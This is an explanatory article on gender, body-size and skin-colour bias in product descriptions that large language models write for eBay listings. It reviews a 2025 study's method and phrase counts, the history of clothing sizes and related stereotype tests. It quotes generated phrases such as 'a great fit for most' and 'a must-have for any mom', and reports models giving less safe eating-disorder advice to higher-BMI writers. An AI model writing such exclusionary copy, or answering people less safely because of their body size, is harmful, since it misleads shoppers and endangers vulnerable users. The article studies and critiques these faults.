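# Gender, body-size and skin-colour norms in AI-generated marketing text

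## How product descriptions are generated and what counts as bias in them

A product description is the short text on a shop page that describes an item and encourages people to buy it. Since 2023, large online marketplaces have offered to generate this text for sellers using a large language model, a computer program trained on a vast amount of writing to produce more of it. The descriptions are usually fluent, but some contain assumptions about people. A model may present a medium dress as suitable for women of every size, or recommend the same jeans to boys for their toughness and to girls for their flattering shape.

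Researchers treat such faults as a form of social bias. Most of what they know about it in product descriptions comes from *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions* (Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues, 2025), a study of eBay. Much of the evidence concerns clothing, since clothes come in sizes and shops sort them by gender.

### From a catalogue record to sales copy

An eBay seller creates a listing, which is the whole shop page for an item. The seller types a title, picks one of eBay's categories and can state the item's condition. Optional fields, which eBay calls aspects, hold structured details such as size, colour or brand. In the system that Kelly and colleagues studied, this information was the model's only input.

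One of their records describes a pair of athletic shoes that a seller listed in September 2023. The title is "New Balance Men's 460v3", and the condition is new with box. The category path runs from Clothing, Shoes & Accessories through Men and Men's Shoes to Athletic Shoes. The aspects include the style (sneaker), upper material (mesh), brand and department (men). Department is a catalogue field that assigns an item to men, women, boys, girls or unisex.

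GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that eBay was using at the time, produced three sentences from this record. They introduce a versatile shoe "built for daily life", praise its breathable upper and its comfort, and end by claiming that "this shoe can do it all". The brand, the model number and the mesh come from the record. GPT-3.5 added the rubber outsole and the soft midsole, perhaps from training text about this shoe, perhaps from what is usual in similar shoes. It also added the reasons to buy, since nothing in the record concerns daily life or versatility.

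Assumptions about people can enter mostly through these additions. A catalogue record only lists facts, so a model has to imagine a buyer, an occasion or a benefit to make the text persuasive. The shoe paragraph shows no bias of this kind. Its record has men in the department field, but the text never mentions men. The record for a pre-owned peacock necklace in the same study had no department field, and the model suggested wearing it on a night out without guessing the wearer's gender. Any sentence a model adds could therefore introduce bias, but the task does not require it.

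Developers first pre-train such a model on a very large body of text. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples from the trade. When a seller asks for a description, the marketplace sends the model a prompt containing an instruction and the item's data. *A Survey on Fairness of Large Language Models in E-Commerce* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists commercial and academic systems, both pre-trained and fine-tuned. Researchers who build description generators have mostly judged the output by measuring its overlap with a reference text or by asking people to rate its faithfulness, fluency and attractiveness. A description could score well on all of these and still present one dress size as normal. Kelly and colleagues state that nobody before them had investigated bias in this task. The survey by Ren and colleagues partly supports this, since it covers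 product reviews, recommendations, translation and customer questions but has no section on generated descriptions.

In September 2023, the same month as the New Balance record, eBay's *Generative AI-enabled description and background* announced AI-generated descriptions to sellers in the United Kingdom. The Australian version of the notice, eBay's *You can now list faster and easier with AI-powered features*, promised an "attention-grabbing" description at the touch of a button. Sellers may use the suggested text as it is or edit it before publishing it, and eBay reminds them that they remain responsible for the listing's accuracy. An accurate description can still be biased, however, and a seller in a hurry has little reason to check for anything beyond accuracy.

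Such tools were common by 2026. *Ensuring Small Businesses Benefit from the AI Revolution*, on eBay's policy site, describes a tool that uses a seller's photographs to draft the title, description, category and a suggested price. eBay presents the tool as a remedy for the "cold start" problem, in which new sellers feel overwhelmed by the number of fields they have to fill in. Value Added Resource's *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business* quotes eBay's count of more than 10 million sellers and 300 million listings using generative AI as of 2025. These figures do not show how many sellers kept the generated description.

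eBay's chief executive, Jamie Iannone, announced a further version in February 2026, and according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026) it uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to build listings "from images alone". In November the company promoted a wider release. Morton (2026), in *eBay Promotes Existing Magical Listing AI As "New"*, pointed out that the technology had been available since February and got eBay's representative to confirm that the news was the number of sellers who would now have it.

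Amazon also offers generative listing tools to its US sellers, and in May 2025 it added one that drafts a listing in Amazon's style from a few words and a photo, as Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) reported. Poshmark, a resale site known mainly for clothes, has an image-based tool too.

### What counts as bias

Researchers often use the word "bias" without defining it. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024) complain that papers on the subject frequently fail to state whom a model's behaviour harms and why it is harmful. They define social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal outcomes between them, arising from historical and structural differences in power. They add that the term is normative and subjective, and that its meaning depends on context and culture.

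Their survey contains one of the two taxonomies that matter most for product descriptions. The other is in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021), which the same group condensed into a conference paper in 2022. Both separate representational harm, which lies in how a text portrays a group, from allocational harm, which lies in what the group's members receive or fail to receive. Suppose a shop describes every skirt as a way to hide wide hips. The harm is representational because the descriptions portray wide hips as something to conceal. If the shop also charged women with wide hips more, that would be an allocational harm. Kelly and colleagues consider only representational harm.

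One of several more specific faults under that heading is the exclusionary norm, a statement of what is normal or typical that implicitly leaves some people out. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate it with a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. Kelly and colleagues gave their annotators the example of a black cotton-linen dress in size medium, which the model recommended to "women of all ages and sizes". One medium dress cannot fit women of all sizes, so anyone who takes the sentence at face value has to suppose that larger and smaller women do not count.

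Stereotyping links a group to a trait, role, activity or product by generalisation. Under the same theme, Kelly and colleagues include objectification, by which they mean an unwarranted focus on beauty, physical appearance or sexual appeal. In their clothing example, the generated description presents a floral maxi dress as offering "a touch of sexy" and being "sure to turn heads", although the seller had entered only details such as the brand, length and straps.

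Erasure means leaving a group out, or mentioning some groups far more often than others. If a shop's descriptions of unisex hoodies mentioned male wearers a thousand times and female wearers twice, that would be erasure of women, even if no single description were objectionable. Disparate performance means that a model does worse work for some groups than for others. For example, a model might describe the lining, fabric and weather resistance of each men's coat but give each women's coat only two vague adjectives.

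The hoodie and coat examples are invented, but they show why a reader who looks at one description at a time will miss some kinds of bias. Weidinger and colleagues write that stereotyping may be plain in a single text or may consist of repeating "a seemingly harmless association". Describing one women's coat as good for running errands is unobjectionable, but if descriptions mention errands again and again for women and hardly ever for men, that pattern is a stereotype.

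Gallegos and colleagues put the comparison between groups into a formula. Let M(G) be some measured property of the output for group G, and M(G′) the same property for another group. The output satisfies group fairness if

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap that one is prepared to accept. In product descriptions M could be the share of texts that contain a call to action, a phrase that urges the reader to buy, such as "order today". The formula is exact, but it leaves both M and ε to the person who applies it, and the survey is explicit that this choice is subjective.

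A stricter condition, called invariance, requires a model to produce outputs that are the same by some chosen measure when two inputs differ only in the group they mention. Two catalogue records that differ only in the gender attached to the product are one such counterfactual pair. Kelly and colleagues used these pairs to separate the effect of gender from real differences between men's and women's goods. Full invariance may not be desirable. Men's and women's jeans, for example, differ in cut, and a shopper may want to know that.

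Definitions of bias vary between sources, which affects which product descriptions count as biased. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotypes as "negative, generally immutable abstractions" about a group. Kelly and colleagues drop the word "negative". Their guidelines include a bicycle "ideal for men who love to cycle" as an example of a stereotype. The phrase isn't negative about men, so on a strict reading it would not meet the older definition. The broader definition seems right for advertising, which flatters far more often than it insults, but it covers many more descriptions. Kelly and colleagues also broaden the definition of exclusionary norms. Gallegos and colleagues tie these norms to the normality of a dominant group, whereas Kelly and colleagues ask only whether a statement of what is typical implicitly excludes somebody.

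Weidinger and colleagues themselves raise a reasonable objection to treating every such statement as a fault. An inference that is commonly correct can be both useful to readers and exclusionary. Much of the clothing on eBay is second-hand, and a seller often has a single garment, so the size and the intended wearer are among the main things a buyer needs to know. If every mention of them counted as bias, avoiding bias would make the descriptions worse.

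Kelly and colleagues dealt with part of this difficulty by considering where a phrase came from. They told annotators not to flag a blouse "made for women's regular sizes", because "regular" came from the size type, the catalogue field that marks a garment's range as regular, plus, or big and tall. The guidelines also excuse a pencil skirt description that lists work, weddings and cocktail parties, because the seller had entered those occasions. The rule is sensible if the aim is to judge the model, but it leaves unflagged any bias repeated from the catalogue.

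### How the eBay study worked

Kelly and colleagues began with 10,000 randomly chosen eBay products and their English descriptions from September 2023, all written by GPT-3.5. Clothing, shoes and accessories was the largest category, at 22% of the products, ahead of sports memorabilia and collectibles. The researchers took five broad themes of bias from existing taxonomies: toxicity and hate speech, exclusionary norms, stereotyping and objectification, erasure, and disparate performance. They then looked for descriptions that might fall under the first three, because a reader can't detect erasure or disparate performance in a single text.

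In July and August 2024, 20 annotators reviewed the descriptions. Each description was read by one annotator, who answered five questions about it with yes, no or not sure. Kelly and colleagues asked the annotators to err on the side of caution so that nothing would be missed at this stage. The annotators flagged 7,527 descriptions, three-quarters of the total and far more than the researchers had expected.

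The paper attributes this to several misunderstandings and gives one example. Annotators had marked any sentence about whom an item was for, including "great for any baseball fan", as an exclusionary norm. The phrase is harmless under the study's guidelines, which define a group as people who share an identity such as age, religion, gender or physical appearance, because people who are indifferent to baseball are not a group in this sense. But the guidelines also explain exclusionary norms in everyday words, as statements that "could lead to people feeling left out or excluded". Almost every advertisement would fit that description, because it is aimed at some buyers and not others. The annotators appear to have applied the everyday description and forgotten the condition about groups.

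The questionnaire itself may have added to the number of flagged descriptions. One of its five questions asked whether the product data pointed to a social group. For a bicycle with "men" in the department field, the correct answer was yes, although this is not a fault in the description. Kelly and colleagues write that a yes to any question was enough for a flag. If they applied this rule literally, many garments would have been flagged regardless of their descriptions.

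The same 20 people flagged no toxic language in any of the 10,000 descriptions, and an automatic toxicity detector found none either, so carelessness is not a good explanation. They had trouble with a category whose definition depends on how a reader might feel, whereas toxic language has clear signs, such as slurs, insults and threats.

Since 7,527 descriptions were too many for close reading, Kelly and colleagues filtered them with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model that was not itself under study. Each query contained one description and one type of bias, with a definition, worked examples and further examples to prevent misunderstandings that had arisen among the annotators. They told GPT-4o to answer yes in ambiguous cases, but it flagged only 120 descriptions. The lead author then read 200 randomly chosen descriptions that GPT-4o had not flagged and found no bias in them. This result is still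 compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, which would mean roughly 110 missed cases among the some 7,400 unflagged descriptions, nearly as many as GPT-4o flagged.

A later count in the same paper suggests that the working definition changed again. Phrases such as "designed for women" occur in 8.6% of GPT-3.5's descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories, and Kelly and colleagues count them as exclusionary. At that rate, the original 10,000 should contain about 190 descriptions with such a phrase, more than GPT-4o let through for all kinds of bias together. The most likely reason is that phrases that merely repeat the product's department seemed harmless under the annotation guidelines but not to the experts who read the descriptions afterwards. The same short definition therefore produced 7,527 cases when applied one way and 120 when applied another, and the final counts used a third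 standard. Any percentage of "biased descriptions" should therefore be reported with the list of phrases counted as biased.

The four experts worked in either diversity, equity and inclusion or red teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system for faults. Each read 30 of the 120 descriptions and commented freely, with the five themes as a guide. Kelly and colleagues grouped the comments into categories that overlapped as little as possible. They had looked for bias against any social group, but the great majority of the comments concerned gender, and they limited the final list to gender, leaving out a few remarks on religion and skin colour.

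| Category | Theme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Body size assumptions | Exclusionary norms | A size 4 dress as "a great fit for most" |
| Target-group exclusion: saying whom a product is for in a way that leaves out some genders | Exclusionary norms | Pajama pants "designed exclusively for men" |
| Target-group assumptions: naming a gender as buyer or user when the product data mentions none | Stereotyping | A beer sign for the "man cave" |
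| Bias in advertised features | Stereotyping | Appearance for women's clothes, durability for men's jeans |
| Product–activity associations | Stereotyping | A women's coat for "running errands" |
| Persuasion disparities | Disparate performance | More calls to action for men's products |

None of the six listed categories falls under toxicity or erasure. The last has less support in the expert reviews than the other five. The experts had noticed that the calls to action were formulaic, and the researchers then counted them, but no expert had remarked on a difference in persuasion between men's and women's products.

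To find out how common the six faults were, Kelly and colleagues took 50,000 descriptions from each of two models that eBay had used on its live site. GPT-3.5 wrote one set, again from September 2023, and an internal model that eBay had fine-tuned on e-commerce data wrote the other, from July 2024. For four of the categories, the researchers searched the texts for words and phrases. For advertised features and activities, they used 50 counterfactual pairs and had each model write 500 descriptions per pair. The rates varied widely. Body-size language appeared in 14.3% of the internal model's clothing descriptions, while target-group assumptions appeared in fewer than one description in a thousand.

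Anyone with the data can repeat a phrase search, and when the researchers checked 50 flagged texts for each body-size phrase, they found no false positives. However, they took the phrases from the experts' comments, and a model can express the same assumption in words that are not on the list, so the body-size counts are better read as minimums. The counts also cannot be compared directly between the two models, because the models' descriptions date from different months and concern different products.

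### Limits of the evidence

All of the descriptions are in English and come from one marketplace, which sorts adult clothing into men's and women's departments. The counterfactual pairs could therefore only swap one for the other, so the study provides little evidence about how a model would describe clothes for people who are neither men nor women.

All 20 annotators gave their race as white only, and 19 were under 35. People who are seldom the exception may well overlook a sentence that treats their own skin colour as standard. But these annotators flagged three-quarters of what they saw, so they are unlikely to have discarded much. The narrowing that shaped the categories came later, in GPT-4o's answers and the four experts' comments. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have missed some kinds of bias. Only one expert read each of the 120 descriptions, so there is no way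 to tell how often two experts would have agreed.

The annotators and experts worked for an e-commerce company, and one of the paper's four authors, Mohammad Tahaei, was at eBay. Without that connection, the researchers would probably not have had 100,000 descriptions from live use. But they based their categories entirely on remarks from people inside the industry, and shoppers had no part in the process. A larger woman reading about the size 4 dress might have had different complaints than a professional reviewer.

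A more serious gap is that the study includes no human-written descriptions. I think this limits what we can conclude from the numbers more than any other gap.

The 14.3% rate may be higher or lower than the rate in descriptions eBay's sellers would write on their own. Kelly and colleagues list this comparison as future work. Until someone makes it, their figures show how often the faults occur in generated text, but not whether the models made product descriptions worse.

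The models studied are also older than eBay's current tool, which starts from photographs, whereas GPT-3.5 and the 2024 internal model wrote from text fields. A photograph can show a person wearing the garment, which gives a model cues about gender and body that the New Balance record did not contain, so the old rates may be too high or too low for the current tool. The new tool may also write fewer descriptions. Value Added Resource's *Magical Listing Revisited* reports a 2026 test in which the description stayed blank until the seller opened it. If the seller didn't open it, the tool copied in the AI-written title.

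Nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer models as of December 2026. The nearest work is *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025), which tested how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B associate product categories with gender in online shopping data. Llama's results are log odds ratios, where zero means no association, negative values lean male and positive values lean female. Headphones scored −2.07, computer processors −1.68, eyelash curlers 2.13 and kitchen appliances 1.29. When the prompt asked the model to avoid biases and stereotypes, the value for bras fell from 1.62 to 0.28, but jewellery was still at 1.83 and video cards at −1.30.

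Some of these associations are true of most buyers, as with menstrual cups, but the one for kitchen appliances is harder to defend on that ground. Predicting a shopper's gender is also a different task from writing about a product. A model can associate a product with one gender and still keep that association out of the copy. For example, more than 99.9% of GPT-3.5's descriptions did not name a gender that the product data had not mentioned.

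## Statements about body size and fit

A description that only states a garment's size, such as "this dress is a size 4", does not exclude anyone in an objectionable way. The problem arises when a model presents the size as a reason to buy. One of the experts who reviewed eBay's descriptions for Kelly and colleagues attributed this to a model "trying to 'sell' the product a little too enthusiastically".

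### Three kinds of statement

Kelly and colleagues group the resulting sentences in one category, body size assumptions. The sentences have different faults, though, and only some make checkable claims.

Some descriptions imply that only certain bodies are normal. Calling a garment "ideal for regular-sized women" implies that other women are irregular, even if the statement about fit is accurate. Kelly and colleagues therefore counted "regular size" only when it described the wearer. They accepted "the shirt is a regular size L", which repeats a term from the catalogue's size-type field.

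Other descriptions present one garment as fitting nearly everyone. GPT-3.5, for example, called a size 4 dress "a great fit for most". A reviewer denied this and added that the claim could make anyone who is not a size 4 feel excluded. Models also base such claims on stretch fabric, adjustable straps or compression. In one description, trousers with an adjustable waistband "will effortlessly adapt to your body", where "your" could refer to any reader. An adjustable waistband does fit more people than a fixed one, but its range is still limited.

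Still other descriptions assume a body shape. A writer who says a fitted dress "will show off your curves" assumes that the reader has curves, without claiming anything about what is normal or how many people the dress fits. A woman with a straight figure is left to conclude that the copy is meant for somebody else. "Curves" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a narrow waist between a fuller bust and hips or be a polite term for a large body. Kelly and colleagues describe this wording as specific to women's clothing.

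### The argument about "all shapes and sizes"

People usually mean "all shapes and sizes" as a welcome. Kelly and colleagues nevertheless count it as exclusionary when a model writes that "a size L ensures a comfortable fit for all shapes and sizes", and their objection to the size M dress for "women of all ages and sizes" is the same. They state it in a single line. Spelled out for the dress, the argument needs something like the following steps:

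1. The item for sale is one dress in size M.
2. A size M dress fits only a limited range of bodies.
3. The description presents the dress as suitable for women of all sizes.
4. A reader who accepts both the size and the recommendation has to take "all sizes" to mean the sizes near M.
5. A sentence that is true only if some women drop out of "all" treats the remaining women as the norm.
6. Therefore the sentence expresses an exclusionary norm.

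Premises 1 and 3 come directly from the record and the generated text. Premise 2 holds for an ordinary dress but not for a shawl, for which the same words would be true and harmless. The argument depends most on premise 4, which is doubtful.

A woman who wears a size 24 and sees a medium dress recommended to all sizes is more likely to think that the sentence is false, or that it is the kind of thing shops write, than to conclude that her own size doesn't count. On this view, the description is inaccurate because it includes too many people rather than too few. According to the annotation guidelines, the phrase is a problem because it excludes "other body sizes", but there are no sizes other than all sizes, unless the reader has already narrowed the phrase in the way premise 4 describes.

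Kelly and colleagues could reply that a statement can be both inaccurate and exclusionary. A description that calls a polyester dress silk misleads every buyer alike. If a description promises that a medium fits everybody, a buyer who wears a medium loses nothing, but a buyer who wears a 24 receives a dress she can't put on. This reply is sound, but it supports a different criticism. It shows that the description serves some women worse than others, which is closer to disparate performance, and leaves open whether the sentence expresses any view of what is normal.

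If the shop stocked the dress in every size from 00 to 30, "Suitable for women of all sizes" would be true and hardly anyone would object to it. "Ideal for regular-sized women" is objectionable even if it is true. "A great fit for most" has both faults when the dress is a size 4, because it is false and it also implies that every woman outside "most" has an unusual body. That implication does not depend on premise 4.

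The "regular" and "most" phrases are therefore clear examples of exclusionary norms. "All sizes", written about a single garment, is better described as an inaccuracy that disadvantages particular people. The researchers counted all of these phrases together, which affects how the published rates can be interpreted.

### How often the phrases occur

To measure body size assumptions, Kelly and colleagues searched clothing descriptions for a list of phrases that were universal ("all shapes", "any size", "all bodies", "fits any woman"), near-universal ("most sizes", "most body types", "fits most women") or about normality ("regular sized women", "normal size", "normal woman"). For men's clothing, they replaced "woman" and "women" with "man" and "men". At least one phrase appeared in 14.3% of the descriptions from eBay's internal model and 10.1% of those from GPT-3.5.

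| Model | Women's clothing | Men's clothing | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay's internal model | 14.3% of 2,183 | 14.2% of 1,874 | 0.1 points | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7% of 2,649 | 9.4% of 2,250 | 1.3 points | 1.5 |

The last column follows from the published percentages and sample sizes. It expresses the gap as a multiple of the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

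Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of descriptions, and p is the rate in both groups combined. For GPT-3.5, the numerator is 0.013 and the denominator is about 0.0086, so z is 1.5. A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant when z exceeds 1.96, so neither gap is significant. If GPT-3.5 had no real tendency to use these phrases more for women, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its gap runs from −0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, so a modest difference remains possible.

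The nearly equal rates are surprising because the expert reviews had pointed to size assumptions particularly in products aimed at women. The most likely explanation is that the list omits "curves", the one kind of wording that the researchers describe as specific to women's clothes. It covers only claims about normal bodies and universal fit, which appear in the generated text for both men's and women's clothes. The nearly equal rates therefore can't show that the models treat men's and women's bodies alike.

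"Curves" is not the only omission. The table below compares the list with seven phrases that Kelly and colleagues themselves present as faulty.

| Wording | Kind of statement | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Size L, "a comfortable fit for all shapes and sizes" | Fits nearly everyone | Yes |
| Stretch denim "for bodies of all shapes and sizes" | Fits nearly everyone | Yes |
| "Ideal for regular-sized women" | Some bodies are normal | Yes, if the search ignores the hyphen |
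| Size M, for "women of all ages and sizes" | Fits nearly everyone | No |
| Size 4, "a great fit for most" | Fits nearly everyone | No |
| Trousers that "adapt to your body" | Fits nearly everyone | No |
| A dress to "show off your curves" | Assumed body shape | No |

The search would miss four of the seven phrases. It would miss the one for the size M dress because "ages and" separates "all" from "sizes", and the one for the size 4 dress because the listed phrase is "fit for most women" and the model's text stops at "most". Seven is too few to estimate how much the search misses overall, but the internal model's true rate is probably well above 14.3%.

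The rate may also be too high, for a different reason. Kelly and colleagues report one total for the whole list of phrases, so anyone who regards "all sizes" as an inaccuracy can't tell how much to subtract. It could be most of the total, since "all shapes and sizes" is a common expression. The 14.3% is best understood as the share of clothing descriptions that contain certain overreaching phrases about size. An unknown number of those descriptions state or imply that some bodies are normal.

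### How clothing sizes came to encode a standard body

In women's clothing, "regular" results from decisions about which women to measure and which customers to serve, though it looks like a plain fact about a garment.

Men's clothing had standard sizes before women's clothing did. According to *Short History of Ready-Made Clothing*, home workers made most uniforms to measure at the start of the American Civil War, and manufacturers began building factories as the war went on. The US Department of Agriculture did not begin its large survey of women's measurements, which covered seven states, until 1939. O'Brien and Shelton published the results in *Women's measurements for garment and pattern construction* (1941). Seamwork's *The Origins of Clothing Sizes* (2016) describes the survey as an attempt to help a struggling industry, because altering its badly fitting clothes could cost more than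 buying a custom-made garment.

The survey's staff recorded the weight of 14,698 women and took 58 measurements of each. But women had to be white to be included in the final statistics. Seamwork reports that the staff measured some women who were not white and then left out their data. In an essay on sizing in the online magazine The Pudding, Diehm (2026) says that the women were also mostly young, and notes that age and race both affect body proportions. A survey of young white women would therefore have given a skewed picture of everyone else, however many women it included.

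The government later turned such measurements into a commercial standard. It also drew on a group of women from the Army, who were "almost certainly fitter than the typical American woman", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Women's clothing sizes convey vanity, insanity* (2015). A revised standard followed in the early 1970s. Its abstract, in a database of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as voluntary and mentions adjustments for the effect of foundation garments such as girdles. By 1983 the government had dropped the standard, and manufacturers could define sizes as they pleased.

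ASTM International, a private organization, now publishes size tables that brands may follow or ignore. ASTM didn't claim that its 1995 tables represented the population. Diehm quotes its explanation that the measurements came from "designer experience" and "market observations". This is a circular way to learn about women's bodies, because a company that makes only small sizes will observe a market of small customers.

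The same size number has also come to mean larger measurements. In vanity sizing, manufacturers put a smaller number on the same measurements, because women who need a larger size than they expected are less likely to buy. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the measurements of a size 12 in 1958 had become a size 6 by 2011. Diehm finds that the waist of ASTM's size 8 grew by 2.5 inches between the 1995 and 2021 tables. A second-hand marketplace sells clothes from all of these decades, so "size 12" alone may not give a model enough information to state how big a dress is or how many people it would fit.

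The split between regular and plus sizes has a basis in manufacturing. Designers often start with a size 8 sample and scale it up and down by a formula, a process manufacturers call grading. This distorts the proportions in the larger sizes, and most regular ranges stop at 16. Plus sizes have no agreed starting point. Anderson (2013), in *The funny math of clothing sizes*, gave the usual definition as 14 and up, and reported that plus sizes made up only about 9% of the $190 billion spent annually on clothes. Among the 15 brands whose charts Diehm compared in 2025, some plus ranges start at 12 and others at 18, so a woman who wears a 14 can be plus-size in one shop and regular in the next. The phrase "regular-sized women" in AI-generated text presents a brand's stocking decision as a characteristic of the customer.

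### "Fits most" and the sizes women wear

The claim that a garment fits most women is easier to test than most advertising claims. Christel and Dunn (2017) compared national health measurements with the ASTM clothing size tables and found that the average American woman wears a misses size 16 to 18, equivalent to a women's plus size 20W. According to Time's *The Average American Woman Wears a Size 16, Study Says*, the study used the waist measurements of more than 5,500 women over 20 and found that waists had grown by 2.6 inches in 21 years.

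Diehm repeated the comparison with data from 2021 to 2023 on 3,121 women aged 20 and over. The median waist was 37.7 inches, a size 18 in ASTM's current table. The median woman in her twenties is a size 14 and the median 15-year-old is a size 10, so women's clothes fit teenagers better than they fit adult women. Fewer than 10% of adult women have a waist that fits a size 8 or smaller.

Size 4 is one of several sizes that share this 10%, so a size 4 dress can't be a great fit for most women, and no other single size would do much better. ASTM's twelve sizes, from 00 to 20, cover about 15 inches of waist, or roughly 1.4 inches between sizes. Even a dress that stretched from a size 10 to the median waist would fit fewer than half of American women, because half have larger waists and some have waists smaller than a size 10. The phrase "regular-sized women" has a similar problem, because if regular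 ranges stop at 16 and the median is 18, the women the trade calls regular are a minority.

The CDC's *Body Measurements* gives an older average waist of 38.7 inches for 2015 to 2018. Diehm's lower figure does not necessarily mean that waists have since shrunk, because it is a median and the CDC's is a mean, which a relatively small number of very large measurements pulls upwards. The mean is also higher than the median for women's weight, at 171.8 pounds compared with 162.0 in the National Center for Health Statistics figures for 2021 to 2023.

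Sizes vary between brands, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 18. Quartz's *The average American woman is not a size 16* compared jeans at the Mall of America and found that a size 16 fitted a 31-inch waist at one brand and a 39-inch waist at two others. But this variation doesn't justify the claim about the size 4 dress. A 4 would have to run several sizes large to fit even the smallest women in the range that "most" requires, and some dresses labelled 4 will be smaller than the table implies.

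The comparison uses only waist measurements, but a dress also has to fit the bust and hips. eBay's shoppers are also not a random sample of American women, and a shopper who has filtered the results by size may read "most" as "most people looking at this page". These limits could change the percentages, but probably not enough to make a size 4 fit the majority.

Measurements also suggest that the assumed body shape is uncommon. Diehm cites a 2007 study in which 49% of American women had a rectangular figure and only 12% a true hourglass. Size charts are nonetheless usually based on a defined waist. In J.Crew's chart, the waist is exactly 10 inches smaller than the hips in every size, so trousers that fit the median woman's waist would be at least 6 inches too big at her hips. A description that promises to show off the reader's curves is wrong about most readers if "curves" means an hourglass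 figure. If the word only means a body that isn't flat, the promise applies to many more women but gives them very little information about the dress.

### Body-shape stereotypes in language models

These faults could come from sales clichés alone, but there is separate evidence that language models associate body size with other qualities.

*"You are Beautiful, Body Image Stereotypes are Ugly!" BIStereo* (Asad, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tests for stereotypes about appearance. One part consists of sentence pairs that differ only in a physical description. Of these, 15,048 concern body shape and use the words "fat", "overweight", "thin" and "underweight". The sentences may also contain a word such as "gorgeous" or "ugly". If a model assigns higher probability to "gorgeous" sentences when the woman is thin, and to "ugly" sentences when she is fat, it has learned to link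 looks with size.

In another part of the tests, the researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini generate stereotypes, and five annotators from different Indian states judged whether each was familiar. All five recognised the stereotypes of the slim girl as desirable and the muscular man as sexy, and four recognised those of the overweight woman as lethargic and the obese man as lazy. This shows only that the models can recite stereotypes on request, as a sociologist could.

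The analogy test that Asad and colleagues built from this material comes closer to measuring bias. Each question pairs a favoured group with a good quality, and the model must complete the analogy for a disfavoured group with either the stereotype or an equally good quality. A question about body shape might run "slim woman is to elegant as overweight woman is to", with "lethargic" and "elegant" as the options. A model with no preference would choose the stereotype about half the time. In questions about women, Mistral chose it 54% of the time, Gemma 62%, Llama 3.1 68% and Llama 3 70%. In questions about men, the four models ranged from 43.2% to 52.2%, close to an even split. The percentages combine body shape with skin colour, height, clothing and other features, so they don't show how much of the preference concerns size.

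More recent models also react to body size. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.6, adding short biographies that varied the writer's gender, race and body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared). The comparison works like the counterfactual pairs in the eBay study. Another model, Claude, graded each answer in seven categories of risk, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the percentage of available points earned.

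Writers with a low BMI got safer answers than writers with a high BMI. The difference was about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and about 25 for Qwen, while the differences by gender and race were mostly below five points. Wang and colleagues say the results are consistent with a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. Stereotyping may not explain the whole BMI gap. The biographies also gave the writer's target BMI, and a thin person's wish to stay thin or become thinner is a recognised warning sign of anorexia, so some extra caution is justified. That doesn't excuse giving riskier advice to heavier people who ask the same question on the same eating disorder forum.

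Neither study tested product descriptions. Asad and colleagues mostly asked models to choose between ready-made sentences, and Wang and colleagues gave them an explicit body size. A model writing about a size 4 dress is given only the garment's size, not a person's body size. The studies make it plausible that learned associations with body size contribute to phrases such as "show off your curves", but a direct test would need pairs of catalogue records that differ in garment size instead of gender.

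## Statements about which gender a product is for

Kelly and colleagues distinguish target-group exclusion from target-group assumption by whether the seller's record names a gender, usually in the department field. Exclusion occurs when the record names one and the model emphasizes it so heavily that other people seem unwelcome. Assumption occurs when the model adds a gender that the record doesn't name. The phrase "for men" could be either fault, so classifying a description requires checking the seller's record.

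### Examples of exclusion and assumption

Several of the experts who reviewed eBay's descriptions objected to hats and pyjama trousers being described as "designed exclusively for men". One wrote that the phrase excludes anyone who doesn't identify as a man, and another that pyjama trousers could be useful to people of any gender. A department field shows where the shop files a garment and doesn't support the word "exclusively".

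Repetition can have a similar effect. A description of black Under Armour track pants in size 5 mentions boys four times in one paragraph. It opens with "your little boy's activewear collection", recommends the pants for "any active young boy", states that they are suitable for boys and closes with "your little boy" enjoying his active lifestyle. A girl who takes a size 5 could wear the same pants, but each mention suggests to her parents that they should look elsewhere.

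The researchers' main example of assumption is a generated description of a baby bottle. The seller's record contains only a title, "Philips Avent Glass Natural Baby Bottle, 8oz, 3pk", and a category path from Baby through Feeding to Baby Bottles, with nothing about who will feed the baby. The description praises the glass as durable and easy to clean, then calls the bottle "a must-have for any mom". Kelly and colleagues point out that associating women with the bottle also associates them with the caretaking it involves.

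Reviewers most often raised the phrase "man cave", which appeared in descriptions of decorations such as beer signs and car posters. The phrase suggests where to hang the item, but it also implies that the owner will be a man.

### How often each occurs

Kelly and colleagues searched their two sets of 50,000 descriptions for certain phrases and for a list of gendered nouns, such as "woman", "ladies", "grandpa" and "dude".

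| Measure | Products | GPT-3.5 | eBay's internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words per description | Clothing, shoes and accessories | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| Phrases such as "made for men" | Clothing, shoes and accessories | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Phrases such as "men and women" | Baby items | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| Phrases such as "men and women" | Toys | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Phrases such as "men and women" | Sporting goods | 3.1% | 2.2% |
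| Target-group assumptions | All 50,000 descriptions | 43 cases | 45 cases |

If clothing, shoes and accessories had the same 22% share as in the researchers' first sample, 8.6% would be about 950 descriptions, compared with 43 in which GPT-3.5 assumed a gender.

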